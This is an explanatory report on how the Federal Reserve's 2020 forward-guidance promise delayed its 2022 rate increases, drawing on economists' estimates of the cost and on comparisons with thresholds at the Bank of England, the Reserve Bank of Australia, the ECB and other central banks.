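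Cieslak and colleagues found that in the September projections, most participants thought inflation risks were on the high side but still forecast low interest rates. The share who thought the risks were on the high side exceeded the share who thought they were on the low side by 0.72, out of a maximum of 1. Yet the fourth-highest forecast for the interest rate a year later was only 0.325 percent. Between 2016 and 2019, much smaller increases in perceived inflation risk were soon followed by higher rate forecasts.

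In November 2021 the committee decided that the economy had made substantial further progress, and the bank began to slow its asset purchases (Federal Reserve, 2022). The condition for raising interest rates did not change.

The December meeting is the best evidence that the promise caused delay. Unemployment had fallen to 4.2 percent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, participants agreed that inflation had "more than met" their criteria, and members stopped describing it as "transitory". Several participants thought the labour market was already largely consistent with maximum employment, and most thought it could get there relatively soon. The committee then voted unanimously to keep the rate near zero until the labour market reached that level. Some participants said a conflict between the two goals could justify raising the rate earlier,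 but the committee did not act on this.

The new statement dropped the inflation conditions, which had been met, and kept the employment condition. Money and Banking's *From inflation targeting to employment targeting* (2021), published two days later, found this hard to reconcile with any kind of inflation targeting. The change did make clear what the committee was waiting for. The committee also doubled the pace of winding down its bond purchases, so that they would end in mid-March instead of a few months later.

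Romer and Romer stress how odd the December decision looks given the effect lag. The committee expected the labour market to reach its goal before any rate increase could noticeably affect the economy. The rate also had to rise by about 2.5 percentage points to reach what the committee considered its normal long-run level, which would take at least several meetings. Policy was therefore bound to keep stimulating the economy well after every condition was met.

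The Federal Reserve raised interest rates on 16 March 2022, when unemployment was 3.8 percent, job openings were at a record and wages were rising at their fastest pace in many years. Participants indicated for the first time at that meeting that the labour market had reached their goal. Twelve-month inflation peaked in June, at 6.8 percent in the first published estimate and 7.1 percent after revision.

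The Federal Reserve's policy became looser during 2021 even though it kept its interest rate fixed. What matters to borrowers is the real rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, and it fell as people came to expect faster price rises. Orphanides (2023), in *Has the Fed Escaped the Forward Guidance Trap?*, argues that the Fed therefore pushed real rates further below zero while the economy was recovering. A commitment that only postponed tightening would have been less harmful, because policy would not have loosened further the longer the commitment lasted.

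### The dispute over average inflation targeting

Romer and Romer blame the Federal Reserve's delayed response mostly on its ambitious employment condition and less on its refusal to act on forecasts. They do not blame average inflation targeting, because inflation made up for its earlier shortfall so quickly. They also do not blame the rule against responding to employment above its maximum, because the committee did not think employment had reached the maximum until March 2022.

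Eggertsson and Kohn, like Cieslak and colleagues, agree that the new policy delayed the response, but they put more of the blame on average targeting and the one-sided employment goal. Eggertsson and Kohn accept that inflation had arguably satisfied the averaging goal by spring 2021, but argue that a committee that has just promised to seek inflation above target may tolerate too much of it. Some remarks from the time fit this account. In September 2021, James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Fed, said that inflation would stay above target for the whole forecast period and called this "a good thing" because the Fed was delivering on its framework. Cieslak and colleagues add that, after years of inflation below 2 percent, the Fed needed to show that it meant what it had said.

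The argument about the one-sided goal depends on the effect lag, because a central bank has to set its rate before it knows how many people will be in work when the rate takes effect. If it counts only shortfalls as failures, it will favour low rates to make a shortfall less likely, even if employment then often overshoots. Eggertsson and Kohn suggest that such a goal may also affect how policymakers read conflicting data. They compare this to packing for a trip when one forecast is for rain and another is for sun. A person who badly wants to avoid getting wet may pack a raincoat even if the rain forecast is the less reliable one. A committee that mainly fears unemployment may likewise give more weight to whichever indicator shows a weak labour market.

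*Did the Fed Do What It Said?* (Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that after 2020 the Fed's interest rate responded strongly to average inflation and not to current inflation. This gives some support to the critics of average targeting over Romer and Romer. But average inflation lags current inflation, so a central bank that was slow for some other reason could produce a similar pattern.

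Romer and Romer have the better case on the formal conditions. By mid-2021 nothing in the averaging goal prevented a rate increase, and in December the committee named employment as the only condition it was still waiting for. Their evidence is weaker against the claim that the new strategy made policymakers more relaxed about inflation, since such an attitude might not appear in the minutes as a reason. The disagreement matters less for December, because all three papers note that the promise tied the rate to employment regardless of inflation.

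### Slow data, a high threshold, or a bad forecast

Slow inflation statistics explain almost none of the nine months between mid-2021 and the Federal Reserve's rate increase in March 2022. By the end of April 2021, the lag in the twelve-month figure had delayed the warning by about five months. But even with an instant reading, the Federal Reserve would not have raised rates sooner, because its employment condition had not yet been met.

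The labour market indicators matter more. Eggertsson and Kohn compare several that the committee could have used:

| Indicator | Earlier benchmark | March 2021 | March 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment rate | 3.5% before the pandemic | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Share of prime-age adults in work | 80.4% before the pandemic | 76.8% | 80% |
| Vacancies per unemployed worker | 0.63, average for 1993 to 2008 | 0.88 | about 2 |

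In March 2021 unemployment suggested plenty of slack in the labour market, while vacancies already suggested it was tight. Both could be true because the pandemic had shifted spending from services to goods, and job seekers did not necessarily have the skills employers wanted. Vacancies outnumbered unemployed workers from May 2021, ten months before the rate increase. Kaplan and researchers at the Dallas Fed warned in May that the labour market was tight, based partly on the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers, but this had little apparent effect on the committee.

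In December 2021 a couple of participants also mentioned that one of the committee's indicators, labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work), has historically lagged improvements in the labour market. Vacancies look like the obvious choice of indicator only in hindsight. Eggertsson and Kohn note that the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers was already very high shortly before the pandemic, when inflation was below target, so a trigger based on it might have given a false alarm then.

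The ambitious reading of "maximum employment" explains only the last part of the Federal Reserve's delay in raising rates. Committee members put the long-run sustainable unemployment rate at about 4 percent, and unemployment fell below that in the figures published in early January 2022, as Lincoln Daily News' *Fed on the cusp of 'maximum employment' goal; not everyone has benefited* reported. A plain 4 percent trigger would therefore have been met in time for the meeting of 25 and 26 January, only seven weeks before the actual increase. If the committee had agreed in December with the several participants who thought the labour market had already reached maximum employment, it would have raised rates three months earlier than it did.

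More of the delay came from requiring the committee to observe maximum employment before raising rates, when it could have acted on a forecast. In September 2021, the median projection put unemployment at 3.8 percent by the end of 2022, within the time a rate increase takes to have its main effect. Acting on that projection would have brought the first increase forward by six months. The June projections were similar, and acting on them would have brought it forward by nine. Kaplan's September 2020 proposal, which would have left the committee free to act once the economy was on track, would have allowed an increase at either time.

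Past episodes also give reason to doubt a threshold set at a very strong labour market. Romer and Romer found six periods between 1967 and 2018 in which Federal Reserve staff projected unemployment at least half a percentage point below its normal rate over the following year. Inflation rose in all four that began before 1990, the fifth coincided with the dot-com boom and bust, and only the last, in 2017 and 2018, passed without serious trouble. Policymakers had drawn their lessons mainly from that last one. If a labour market this strong tends to produce inflation, a central bank that waits for one before fighting inflation will usually act late.

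The Federal Reserve's wish to finish buying bonds before raising the rate may have added to the delay, but probably only at the end. Powell said in December that he did not think it appropriate to raise the rate while the bank was still buying, and the purchases ended in the same month as the first increase. This position would have ruled out an increase in January even if the committee had considered the labour market ready. Romer and Romer doubt that the wish to finish buying first was decisive, since the committee doubled the pace of the wind-down without advance notice once it wanted to move faster.

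The committee's belief that inflation would pass was mistaken, but it was reasonable for much of 2021. Eggertsson and Kohn show that a measure of underlying inflation, which excludes housing, food, energy and used cars, fell back over the summer before rising again from September. As late as the fourth quarter, both committee members and private forecasters expected inflation of roughly 2.5 percent in 2022, and the Federal Reserve's staff expected 2.1 percent. Even without its promise, the committee might well have waited through the summer given forecasts like these. The belief and the promise were both reasons to wait, so the documents are not enough to separate their effects in those months.

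By September 2021, participants in the Federal Open Market Committee had raised their inflation forecasts and saw most of the risk on the high side, yet their plans for the interest rate hardly moved. In December they gave up the word "transitory" but still waited for the labour market to recover further before raising rates. Outside forecasters apparently expected this. Slides by the economist Carolin Pflueger show that, before the first increase, forecasters who thought inflation would last predicted the same interest rates as those who thought it would pass. This suggests that they expected the date of the first increase to depend on something other than the inflation forecast, though Pflueger herself doubts that the Federal Reserve's new framework explains why markets were slow to expect a strong response to inflation.

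The promise itself therefore probably added three to six months to the delay, from the autumn or December to March. The forecast contributed at least as much as the promise to the earlier part of the wait. This range is a judgement based on the dates, not a statistical estimate. It is consistent with Eggertsson and Kohn's view that the delay was not long given the information policymakers had. It is also consistent with an October 2022 speech by Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor who voted for the promises of September and December 2020 and for the decision to wait in December 2021. In the speech, which Cieslak and colleagues quote, she said one might reasonably argue that this guidance had helped keep policy "too accommodative for too long" in the second half of 2021.

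## Estimates of what the Federal Reserve's delay cost

The Federal Reserve's delay in raising rates mattered only if an earlier increase would have lowered inflation without unacceptable side effects. Economists use models to estimate how much of the rise in inflation a different policy in 2021 would have prevented, and their answers range from very little to about half. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of alternative policy. Some studies move the first rate increase a few months earlier, while others replace the Federal Reserve's whole approach to inflation.

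### What economists expected of thresholds

Simulations before the pandemic supported trigger-based commitments. *The Federal Reserve's Framework for Monetary Policy* (2015), by Federal Reserve economists English, López-Salido and Tetlow, tested the December 2012 thresholds of 6.5 percent for unemployment and 2.5 percent for projected inflation.

They ran a small version of the Fed's main model of the US economy 5,000 times, starting from conditions like those of autumn 2012 and using shocks drawn from 1984 to 2012. In one set of runs, the simulated central bank followed a standard rule that raises the interest rate gradually as inflation rises and the economy recovers. In the others, it held the rate near zero until either threshold was crossed, then returned to the rule. They scored each run by its "loss", the sum of the squared misses on inflation and unemployment and the squared changes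 in the interest rate.

| Unemployment / projected inflation threshold | Median date of first increase | Average loss | Runs that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Q2 2014 | 116.5 | |
| 7.0% / 2.5% | Q1 2015 | 110.5 | 94% |
| 6.5% / 2.5% | Q3 2015 | 108.5 | 91% |
| 5.5% / 2.5% | Q4 2015 | 102.4 | 85% |
| 5.0% / 2.5% | Q4 2015 | 97.9 | 81% |

The thresholds the bank chose delayed the median first rate increase by five quarters and improved the outcome in 91 percent of runs. A lower unemployment threshold produced a larger average gain but worsened the outcome in more runs. The gains were particularly large when later shocks pushed unemployment back up, because an early rate increase would then have been a mistake.

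Crossing a threshold did not oblige the Federal Reserve to raise rates. The Cleveland Fed's *When Might the Federal Funds Rate Lift Off?* (2013) made this point about the words "at least as long as" in the Fed's guidance. In the simulations with thresholds of 6.5 percent for unemployment and 2.5 percent for inflation, the median first increase came three quarters after the median crossing. The actual first increase came in December 2015, close to the simulated date, although the Fed had dropped the numerical thresholds by then.

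These results are weak evidence for the 2020 promise. The shocks came from a period without an inflation surge like that of 2021, and the model assumed that the public understood and believed the promise, though the results held almost as well when the simulated public formed its expectations in a simpler way. The 2012 guidance also released the bank once either threshold was met. Unemployment was already down to 6.1 percent in March 2021, so that wording would have left the committee free to raise its rate a year before it did.

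A committee writing in 2020 would probably have chosen an unemployment threshold below the 6.5 percent used in 2012. Federal Reserve staff simulations dated 12 April 2021 (Federal Reserve, 2021) represented the new policy by holding the rate near zero until unemployment had fallen to 4.1 percent and inflation had reached 2 percent. Unemployment first met that standard in the figures published in January 2022. The inflation threshold in the 2012 wording would not have allowed a much earlier rate increase either, because the committee's median projection for core inflation in 2022 first exceeded 2.5 percent in December 2021.

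### What bond prices suggest

The largest estimate of the cost comes from Bocola, Dovis and colleagues (2024), in *Bond Market Views of the Fed*. They asked whether investors thought the Federal Reserve had become more tolerant of inflation. They could not infer this from the Fed's policy rate, which stayed near zero until March 2022, but investors kept changing their expectations for that rate in later years.

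The yield on an ordinary government bond reflects the interest rates investors expect over its life. The gap between that yield and the yield on an inflation-protected bond reflects the inflation they expect. Bocola and colleagues calculated both expectations from daily data for January 2000 to February 2022, then measured how much expected interest rates moved when expected inflation moved.

For about twenty years, when investors raised their inflation forecast by one percentage point, they raised their interest rate forecast by about 1.5 points, after allowing for the Federal Reserve's habit of moving gradually. From 2020 to 2022, the response fell to about one point. With a response of that size, interest rates only keep pace with inflation, so the real rate does not rise and policy does nothing extra to cool the economy. The drop was clear in expectations for the next five years and faded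 beyond that, which suggests that investors expected the change to be temporary.

Bocola and colleagues then put this change into a model of the economy. The model's central bank responds strongly to current inflation under the older rule and weakly to average inflation over three years under the newer one. The researchers worked out which supply and demand shocks would reproduce the data from late 2020 to early 2022, then ran the same shocks under the older rule. In that simulation, inflation peaked at 5 percent instead of 9. Both figures are annualized quarterly rates of consumer price inflation, so they are higher than the twelve-month figures the Federal Reserve targets. On this estimate, the change in policy accounts for about half of the rise in inflation.

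They call the result an upper bound because inflation today in their model depends on every future real interest rate, and rates further ahead count for more. A change expected in ten quarters moves today's inflation almost eleven times as much as the same change made now. Economists call a milder form of this problem the "forward guidance puzzle", because real households and firms do not seem to react so strongly to distant promises.

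The estimate also covers much more than a late first rate increase. Most of the effect comes from people expecting a softer central bank for several quarters, so raising rates three months earlier and then following the same approach would remove only part of it. Lower inflation in the alternative history also came with lower output, which was about 3 percent below its actual level by the end of 2021.

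In later slides with the same title, Bocola, Dovis and colleagues (2025) report that the bond market response over the five-year horizon fell by between 0.29 and 1.99 depending on the method, with 0.99 as their main estimate. The response fell under every method, but the wide range leaves the size of the policy change uncertain.

Cieślak (2025), in *Discussion of Bond Market Views of the Fed*, repeated the exercise with inflation swaps, contracts whose payments depend on future inflation. She found a response of 0.79 in 2020 to 2022, down from 1.43 in the preceding four years. But the response had been only 0.31 in 2004 to 2007 and 0.36 in 2008 to 2011, so the later drop was not unusual. This seriously weakens the claim that the relationship was stable until the Federal Reserve changed its strategy.

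Cieślak instead attributes part of the change to investors' uncertainty about how the Federal Reserve would respond to inflation, which led them to demand a higher premium for holding long-term bonds. The premium on ten-year bonds rose by as much as 1.44 percentage points between the new strategy and June 2022, while their expectations for short-term rates over the next two years stayed stable until late 2021. If she is right, doubts about the promise raised long-term borrowing costs and undid some of the stimulus. She still considers the delay a mistake in hindsight, but this effect would have reduced the harm it did.

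### Why responding to an average is slow

Cardamone and colleagues estimated how the interest rates the Federal Reserve actually set responded to unemployment, current core inflation, and core inflation averaged over eighteen months. They compared the response in 431 months from 1984 to 2019 with the response in 57 months from August 2020 to May 2025. When the rate was near zero, they used a "shadow rate", an estimate of how far below zero it would have gone if it could have.

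Before 2020, an extra percentage point of current inflation was followed by a rise of 0.03 points in the rate the next month, which built up to nearly 2 points if the inflation lasted. Average inflation had no detectable effect. After August 2020, the response to current inflation was close to zero, and the response to average inflation was 0.17 points a month.

An eighteen-month average reflects a jump in inflation even more slowly than the usual twelve-month figure, so a central bank that responds to it raises its rate slowly at first and keeps raising it after current inflation has stopped rising. Cardamone and colleagues show algebraically that responding to an average is equivalent to a form of interest-rate smoothing, in which today's rate depends heavily on earlier rates.

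In a standard textbook model, the new response to a surge in demand raised the interest rate less than the old response at first and more later, and inflation was higher and more persistent. Fifteen quarters after the shock, prices were about 0.6 percent higher than under the old response. After a supply shock that raised prices and reduced output, the new response did better, with smaller swings in both inflation and output.

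The harm from averaging therefore depends on what caused the inflation. Cardamone and colleagues lean towards demand as the cause, citing research by Giannone and Primiceri, but they acknowledge that economists still dispute this. They also cite an estimate by Duncan, Garcia and Miller that the switch to average targeting raised US inflation by about one percentage point, far less than the four points that Bocola and colleagues attribute to the change in policy.

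With only 57 months of data after 2020, these estimates also cannot rule out that the bank was slow for another reason, such as its employment condition.

### When policy rules would have raised the rate

Policy rules give a date for liftoff, the first rate increase, without a full model of the economy. Cardamone and colleagues calculated the path the rate would have taken if it had responded to actual inflation and unemployment as it did before 2020. It would have started rising much sooner and peaked at a much lower level. This estimate is rough because an earlier increase would have changed inflation and unemployment.

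*Enhancing resilience with natural growth targeting* (Orphanides, 2024) used a rule that does not require an estimate of maximum employment. Each quarter, the central bank compares the projected growth of nominal income, the total value of the economy's output at current prices, with a "natural" growth rate equal to 2 percent inflation plus the growth of the economy's capacity. It then raises its interest rate by half the difference. If capacity grows by 2 percent a year and forecasters expect nominal income to grow by 6 percent, the difference is 2 percentage points and the interest rate goes up by 1 point.

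Forecasters consistently expected nominal income to grow well above the natural rate during 2021, so this rule implies rate increases from early that year, about twelve months before the Federal Reserve's first increase. Orphanides first proposed the rule in 2003, so he did not design it to fit this episode, and he finds that actual policy had stayed fairly close to it since the early 1990s. Its weakness in early 2021 is that an economy recovering from a slump has to grow faster than normal to put people back to work, and a rule based only on growth implies tightening in response.

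The better-known Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor, accounts for the level of activity. Cardamone and colleagues cite 2023 testimony by Taylor and a November 2022 speech by James Bullard, the St. Louis Fed president, who had welcomed above-target inflation a year earlier. Both men argued that the actual rate after the pandemic differed substantially from what a traditional Taylor rule prescribes.

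The rule's liftoff date depends on how much weight it puts on activity. A simple version is:

rate = 0.5 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + w × output gap

The 0.5 at the start is the committee's long-run interest rate of 2.5 percent minus its inflation target. The output gap is how far output is above or below capacity. A common rule of thumb puts it at minus two times the difference between unemployment and its sustainable rate, which the committee put at about 4 percent. Taylor's original rule of 1993 used a weight w of 0.5, and a version he examined in 1999 used 1. With the figures from earlier in this account, the rule gives:

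| Date | Inflation | Unemployment | Rate with w = 0.5 | Rate with w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of April 2021 | 2.3% | 6.1% | 0.9% | below zero |
| September 2021 meeting | 4.2% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| December 2021 meeting | 5.0% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 6.6% |

The 1993 version of the Taylor rule puts the first rate increase in April 2021 at the latest, eleven months before the actual one. The 1999 version puts it between April and September. The rates these versions prescribe for later dates are too high to take literally, because the formula treats all inflation as lasting and lets the rate jump at once. But even with core inflation, 3.6 percent at the September meeting, the 1999 version prescribes a rate of 2.5 percent.

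### The case that the delay cost little

In a reply to Romer and Romer, Employ America (2025), a think tank that campaigns for full employment, concedes that the promise constrained policy in 2021 but blames the committee's forecast for the damage. Powell said in September and November 2021 that the strategy allowed the committee to raise rates before the economy reached maximum employment if inflation required it. The committee did not use this option because, like most private forecasters, it expected inflation to fall.

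Employ America also defends the employment goal. Unemployment was falling quickly in 2021, but in September the share of prime-age adults in work was still two percentage points below its 2019 average. Officials expected people to return to the labour force, as they usually do late in a recovery, and the share later passed its pre-pandemic peak. Inflation fell in 2022 and 2023 while unemployment stayed below 4 percent, which is hard to explain if a tight labour market was the main cause of inflation.

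Employ America mainly argues that raising rates two or three meetings earlier would have changed inflation little, because the inflation was global and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 added to it. It cites a 2024 study by Reifschneider, which found that even an aggressive shift to tightening in mid-2021 would have lowered inflation only modestly and raised unemployment significantly. The Federal Reserve also tightened unusually fast once it started, and might have moved more slowly if it had started earlier.

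The argument about the forecast is only partly convincing. In September 2021 the committee's median projections for 2022 were core inflation of 2.3 percent and year-end unemployment of 3.8 percent. With those numbers, both versions of the Taylor rule above give an interest rate slightly over 3 percent. So even if the committee's optimistic inflation forecast had been right, a conventional rule would have put the rate well above zero by the end of 2022, and many participants were not planning to raise it that far.

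Investors were also more worried about inflation than the professional forecasters. Orphanides reports that the inflation rate implied by two-year swaps passed 3 percent by May 2021 and reached 4 percent by November. These rates were an available warning, but they do not prove that investors foresaw a lasting problem, because swap rates include a risk premium and these covered months in which everyone expected high inflation.

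Employ America is more persuasive about the effect of a short delay. A rate increase in December 2021 would have come two meetings before the actual first increase. Rate increases take a long time to affect inflation, so most of the benefit would have arrived after December 2022, six months after inflation peaked.

Fast tightening could plausibly make up for much of a three-month delay. Starting in June 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 0.75 percentage points at four meetings in a row. At a quarter of a point per meeting, the same 3 points would have taken twelve meetings, or a year and a half. According to Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam, forecasters and investors were highly uncertain about the bank's policy rule before liftoff and learned about it from the increases. That learning probably helped lower inflation with less damage to employment, but it also counts against waiting,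 because an earlier increase would have started it sooner.

A central bank that catches up later does not fully undo the harm from its delay. In the model that Cardamone and colleagues used, a central bank that responded slowly to a demand surge eventually raised its rate further than one that responded quickly, yet prices still ended up higher. Orphanides finds that the Federal Reserve had corrected its mistake by the end of 2022, but that its further increases in 2023 made policy somewhat tighter than his rule prescribed.

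The promise itself probably caused three to six months of delay. That is a small part of what Bocola and colleagues measured, and less than the whole switch to average targeting, which Duncan and colleagues estimate added one percentage point to inflation. A reasonable guess is that the three to six months added well under one point. The wider change in approach, including the choice to stop acting on forecasts, may have added considerably more. None of the models supports the idea that the Federal Reserve could have prevented most of the inflation just by starting a few meetings earlier.

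### The 2025 revision

The Federal Reserve published its own conclusions in August 2025, after a second review of its strategy. It dropped the two main changes it had made in 2020: aiming for inflation above 2 percent to make up for earlier shortfalls, and describing its employment goal only in terms of shortfalls.

Employ America had argued for keeping the word "shortfalls" because the Federal Reserve had often underestimated how low unemployment could safely go. The committee removed the word but still accepted in the new text that employment may at times run above current estimates of its maximum without necessarily endangering price stability. In a speech presenting the revision, Powell said that the earlier wording had never been meant to rule out pre-emptive action, and that such action would probably be warranted if a tight labour market or anything else threatened price stability.

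This again allows the bank to act on a forecast, which matters more for timing than the end of average targeting does. But the revision changed the bank's general strategy, while the promise that constrained it in 2021 was in a separate statement issued after a meeting. The new strategy has no rule for writing such promises. If the interest rate returns to zero, the committee could again promise not to raise it until maximum employment has been observed and every other condition has been met, with an escape clause that nobody expects it to use.

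The Federal Reserve changed its communication again in 2026 under a new chair, Kevin Warsh. *Warsh's Reaction-Function Guidance* (Benigno, 2026) describes a regime shift that began with the committee's meeting of 17 June. A reaction function is how a central bank adjusts its rate to economic conditions. *When Monetary Policy Surprises Stop Translating* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) suggests that the new style of communication may be one reason surprises about the near-term rate now have less effect on long-term rates. The Federal Reserve made its promises of 2012 and 2020 with its rate at zero, and it has not yet had to use either the 2025 strategy or the new style of guidance in that situation.

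## Comparable triggers at other central banks and in bank regulation

If the Federal Reserve's promise delayed its first rate increase, central banks that had promised less should have raised rates sooner. They faced much of the same inflation in 2021, so their decisions are a rough check on the estimate that the promise delayed the increase by three to six months. An earlier British case is also useful, because the Bank of England set a threshold that the economy reached far too soon.

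### The Bank of England's 7 percent threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England (2013) announced that it did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Unemployment was 7.8 percent at the time. The promise would lapse if any one of three "knockouts" occurred:

- The bank's rate-setting committee thought it more likely than not that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead would be at least 2.5 percent, half a point above target.
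- Medium-term inflation expectations were no longer "sufficiently well anchored".
- The bank's separate financial stability committee judged that low rates posed a significant threat which regulators could not contain by other means.

The knockouts served as an escape clause, but the bank had specified in advance what would trigger them, which the Federal Reserve did not do in 2020. A knockout or the 7 percent threshold would release the bank from its promise to wait, but would not oblige it to raise its rate.

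The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that the committee considered economic growth as an indicator but found the data too unreliable. Since 1993, first estimates had shown annual growth rising above 3 percent on four occasions, and statisticians revised two of these away within six months. The latest data showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. A trigger based on growth could therefore have fired on a figure that was later revised.

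Unemployment figures are smoother and statisticians rarely revise them much, but they are slow. The headline rate is a three-month average published about a month and a half after the period ends, so on average it describes the labour market of three months earlier. Its margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, which leaves some doubt about whether unemployment has crossed a threshold.

For inflation, the Bank of England's committee used its own forecast rather than consumer price figures, even though those figures come out within a month and are not revised. It did so because interest rates take time to work and because tax changes or energy prices can push current inflation up temporarily. The Bank recognised that its forecast depended on its estimate of spare capacity in the economy, and so would fail as a warning if that estimate was wrong. The knockout on inflation expectations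 was intended partly as an outside check.

The committee allowed for the effect lag when it set the threshold. Bank staff thought that unemployment could fall to about 6.5 percent in the medium term before pushing up inflation, and the committee expected to start withdrawing support before it fell that far. It therefore set the threshold half a point higher. The Federal Reserve's 2020 promise had no such margin because its threshold was maximum employment.

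The bank's unemployment forecast was much too pessimistic. In August 2013 it expected the rate to stay above 7 percent until the summer of 2016, according to City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*, or until at least late 2016, according to Conway's *Everything you need to know about today's Inflation Report in three charts*. By November it had brought the date forward by about 18 months. Unemployment fell below 7 percent in February 2014, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014), more than two years earlier than the bank first forecast.

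Employment had grown much faster than the Bank of England expected because output per worker had hardly improved and firms needed more staff to meet rising demand. Inflation had fallen from 2.9 percent in June 2013 to 2 percent in December. In the bank's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), the committee concluded that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1 to 1.5 percent of output and that it should not raise the rate yet. It replaced the threshold with a general statement that increases would be gradual when they came.

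The bank did not raise its rate until November 2017, and inflation was close to zero for most of 2015. A rule that forced an increase at 7 percent would have produced a false alarm. The threshold did little damage because crossing it only required the committee to reconsider its policy, although businesses and investors had to adjust to an abrupt change of guidance within six months of the original announcement.

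### Australia's wait for actual inflation

The Reserve Bank of Australia began the pandemic with a condition based on a forecast and then made it stricter. In March 2020 it said it would not raise its rate until it was making progress towards full employment and was confident that inflation "will be sustainably within" its target range of 2 to 3 percent. In November 2020 it changed the test to "actual inflation" and said that meeting it would require much higher wage growth and a tight labour market. It did not expect to raise the rate for at least three years. From February 2021 it gave the date as "2024 at the earliest".

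The Reserve Bank of Australia had a second commitment that made the first harder to change. It had promised to hold down the yield on a government bond with about three years left to run, and by 2021 that was the bond maturing in April 2024. Investors would accept a very low yield on it only if they expected the bank's own rate to stay low until then. The bank acknowledges in its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, completed in November 2022, that bringing forward or removing the date in its guidance would have badly damaged the credibility of the bond target.

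The Reserve Bank of Australia gave up its bond yield target in November 2021, after inflation came in higher than expected and the yield rose above the target. Its central forecast was still for no rate increase until 2024. In February 2022 it said it was "too early to conclude" that inflation was sustainably in the target range. It raised the rate on 3 May 2022, seven weeks after the Federal Reserve.

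The word "sustainably" made the Reserve Bank of Australia's condition depend on wages as well as observed inflation. Governor Philip Lowe said in March 2021 that wage growth would probably have to be above 3 percent, and many commentators took this as a target. Wages tend to lag prices and employment, so the bank had added a second slow indicator to its condition. When the bank finally acted, the official wage index was growing at only 2.3 percent, and the bank relied partly on what businesses were telling its staff.

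The Reserve Bank of Australia reports a perception that it raised rates too late because it was waiting for evidence on wages, but does not say whether it agrees. It says a simpler promise, to wait until inflation was within 2 to 3 percent, would have been better. That promise would have allowed an increase by its November 2021 meeting, six months before the actual one, since inflation in the third quarter was 3.0 percent and the underlying measure, which removes the most extreme price changes, was 2.1 percent. But the bank probably would not have raised rates straight away, because it still expected inflation to be too low for an increase before 2024.

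The bank's main regret is about the date, because the public remembered "2024" and forgot the conditions. When the bank raised the rate in 2022, many people thought it had broken a promise. It had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would weaken the stimulus. It also paid too little attention to what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected. It now prefers general, short-term guidance, though it has not ruled out a stronger promise if its rate is close to zero again.

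### The European Central Bank's forecast condition

In July 2021, after a strategy review, the European Central Bank (ECB) announced three conditions that had to be met before it would raise interest rates. Its forecasts had to show inflation reaching 2 percent well before the end of the forecast period, which runs two to three years ahead, and staying there for the rest of that period. The ECB also had to judge that underlying inflation had already made enough progress to be consistent with 2 percent in the medium term. The first two conditions relied on forecasts and the third on observed data.

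The ECB's forecasts delayed this trigger, which should have been faster than the American one because it let the ECB act before inflation had settled at its target. Inflation in the euro area was 4.9 percent in November 2021, but the ECB's December forecast was for 1.8 percent in both 2023 and 2024. Late in 2021, ECB president Christine Lagarde said the conditions were unlikely to be met in 2022, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's survey of other central banks. In March 2022 the forecast for 2024 was 1.9 percent, a tenth of a point below the target. It reached 2.1 percent on 9 June, when the ECB declared the conditions satisfied.

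A forecast removes the observation lag only if it is right. The ECB's forecasters, like most others, expected inflation to fall back quickly, so a condition that depended on their forecast had the same error. The threshold also gave great weight to small differences in the forecast for two years ahead, which is usually wrong by much more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The ECB also had a rule that it would end its bond purchases shortly before raising rates. In March 2022 it loosened this link, saying that rates would rise "some time after" the purchases ended and that it expected them to end in the third quarter. The purchases ended on 1 July, and the first increase followed on 21 July. The ECB therefore took another six weeks to act after finding that its conditions had been met. The rule may have delayed the increase by more than six weeks if it made policymakers reluctant to consider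 one earlier in the year, but the dates alone can't show this.

### Who moved first

The table lists eight central banks in the order they first raised their rates. Inflation is the latest annual consumer price figure available when each bank made its decision. The US figure is therefore higher than it would be on the index the Federal Reserve targets.

| Central bank | First increase | Inflation at the time | Later peak | Condition for an increase |
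| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 23 September 2021 | 3.4% | 7.5% | Loose: clear signs that the economy was returning to normal |
| New Zealand | 6 October 2021 | 3.3% | 7.3% | Medium: confidence that inflation would stay near 2%, and employment at its maximum sustainable level |
| UK | 16 December 2021 | 5.1% | 11.1% | Loose: clear evidence of significant progress on spare capacity and inflation |
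| Canada | 2 March 2022 | 5.1% | 8.1% | Medium: spare capacity used up, so that inflation would stay at 2% |
| US | 16 March 2022 | 7.9% | 9.1% | Strict: maximum employment and 2% inflation, both observed |
| Sweden | 28 April 2022 | 6.1% | 10.2% | None, but a published forecast of the bank's own rate |
| Australia | 3 May 2022 | 5.1% | 7.8% | Strict: actual inflation sustainably within 2–3% |
| Euro area | 21 July 2022 | 8.6% | 10.6% | Medium to strict: forecast inflation at 2%, progress in underlying inflation, and bond purchases ended first |

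The order in which the central banks raised interest rates gives some support to the view that strict promises cause delay. The central banks of Norway and the UK, which had the loosest conditions, raised rates almost six months and exactly three months before the Federal Reserve, respectively. Those gaps happen to match the range estimated from the American documents. The two central banks that required observed results, the Federal Reserve and the Reserve Bank of Australia, were both in the later half.

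Norway's central bank raised interest rates early, in September 2021. Headline inflation was high because of electricity prices, but underlying inflation was only about 1 percent, well below the bank's 2 percent target. A promise to wait for underlying inflation to reach the target would have ruled out the increase. The bank acted because the economy was recovering and it worried that very low rates were encouraging people to borrow too much for housing.

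Sweden is the clearest counterexample, because its central bank had made no promise tied to inflation or employment, yet it raised its rate six weeks after the Federal Reserve. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that as late as February 2022 the Swedish bank was still forecasting its first rate rise for 2024. A bad forecast was evidently enough to cause a long delay without a trigger. But a published rate forecast may itself become a kind of promise if officials are embarrassed to abandon it.

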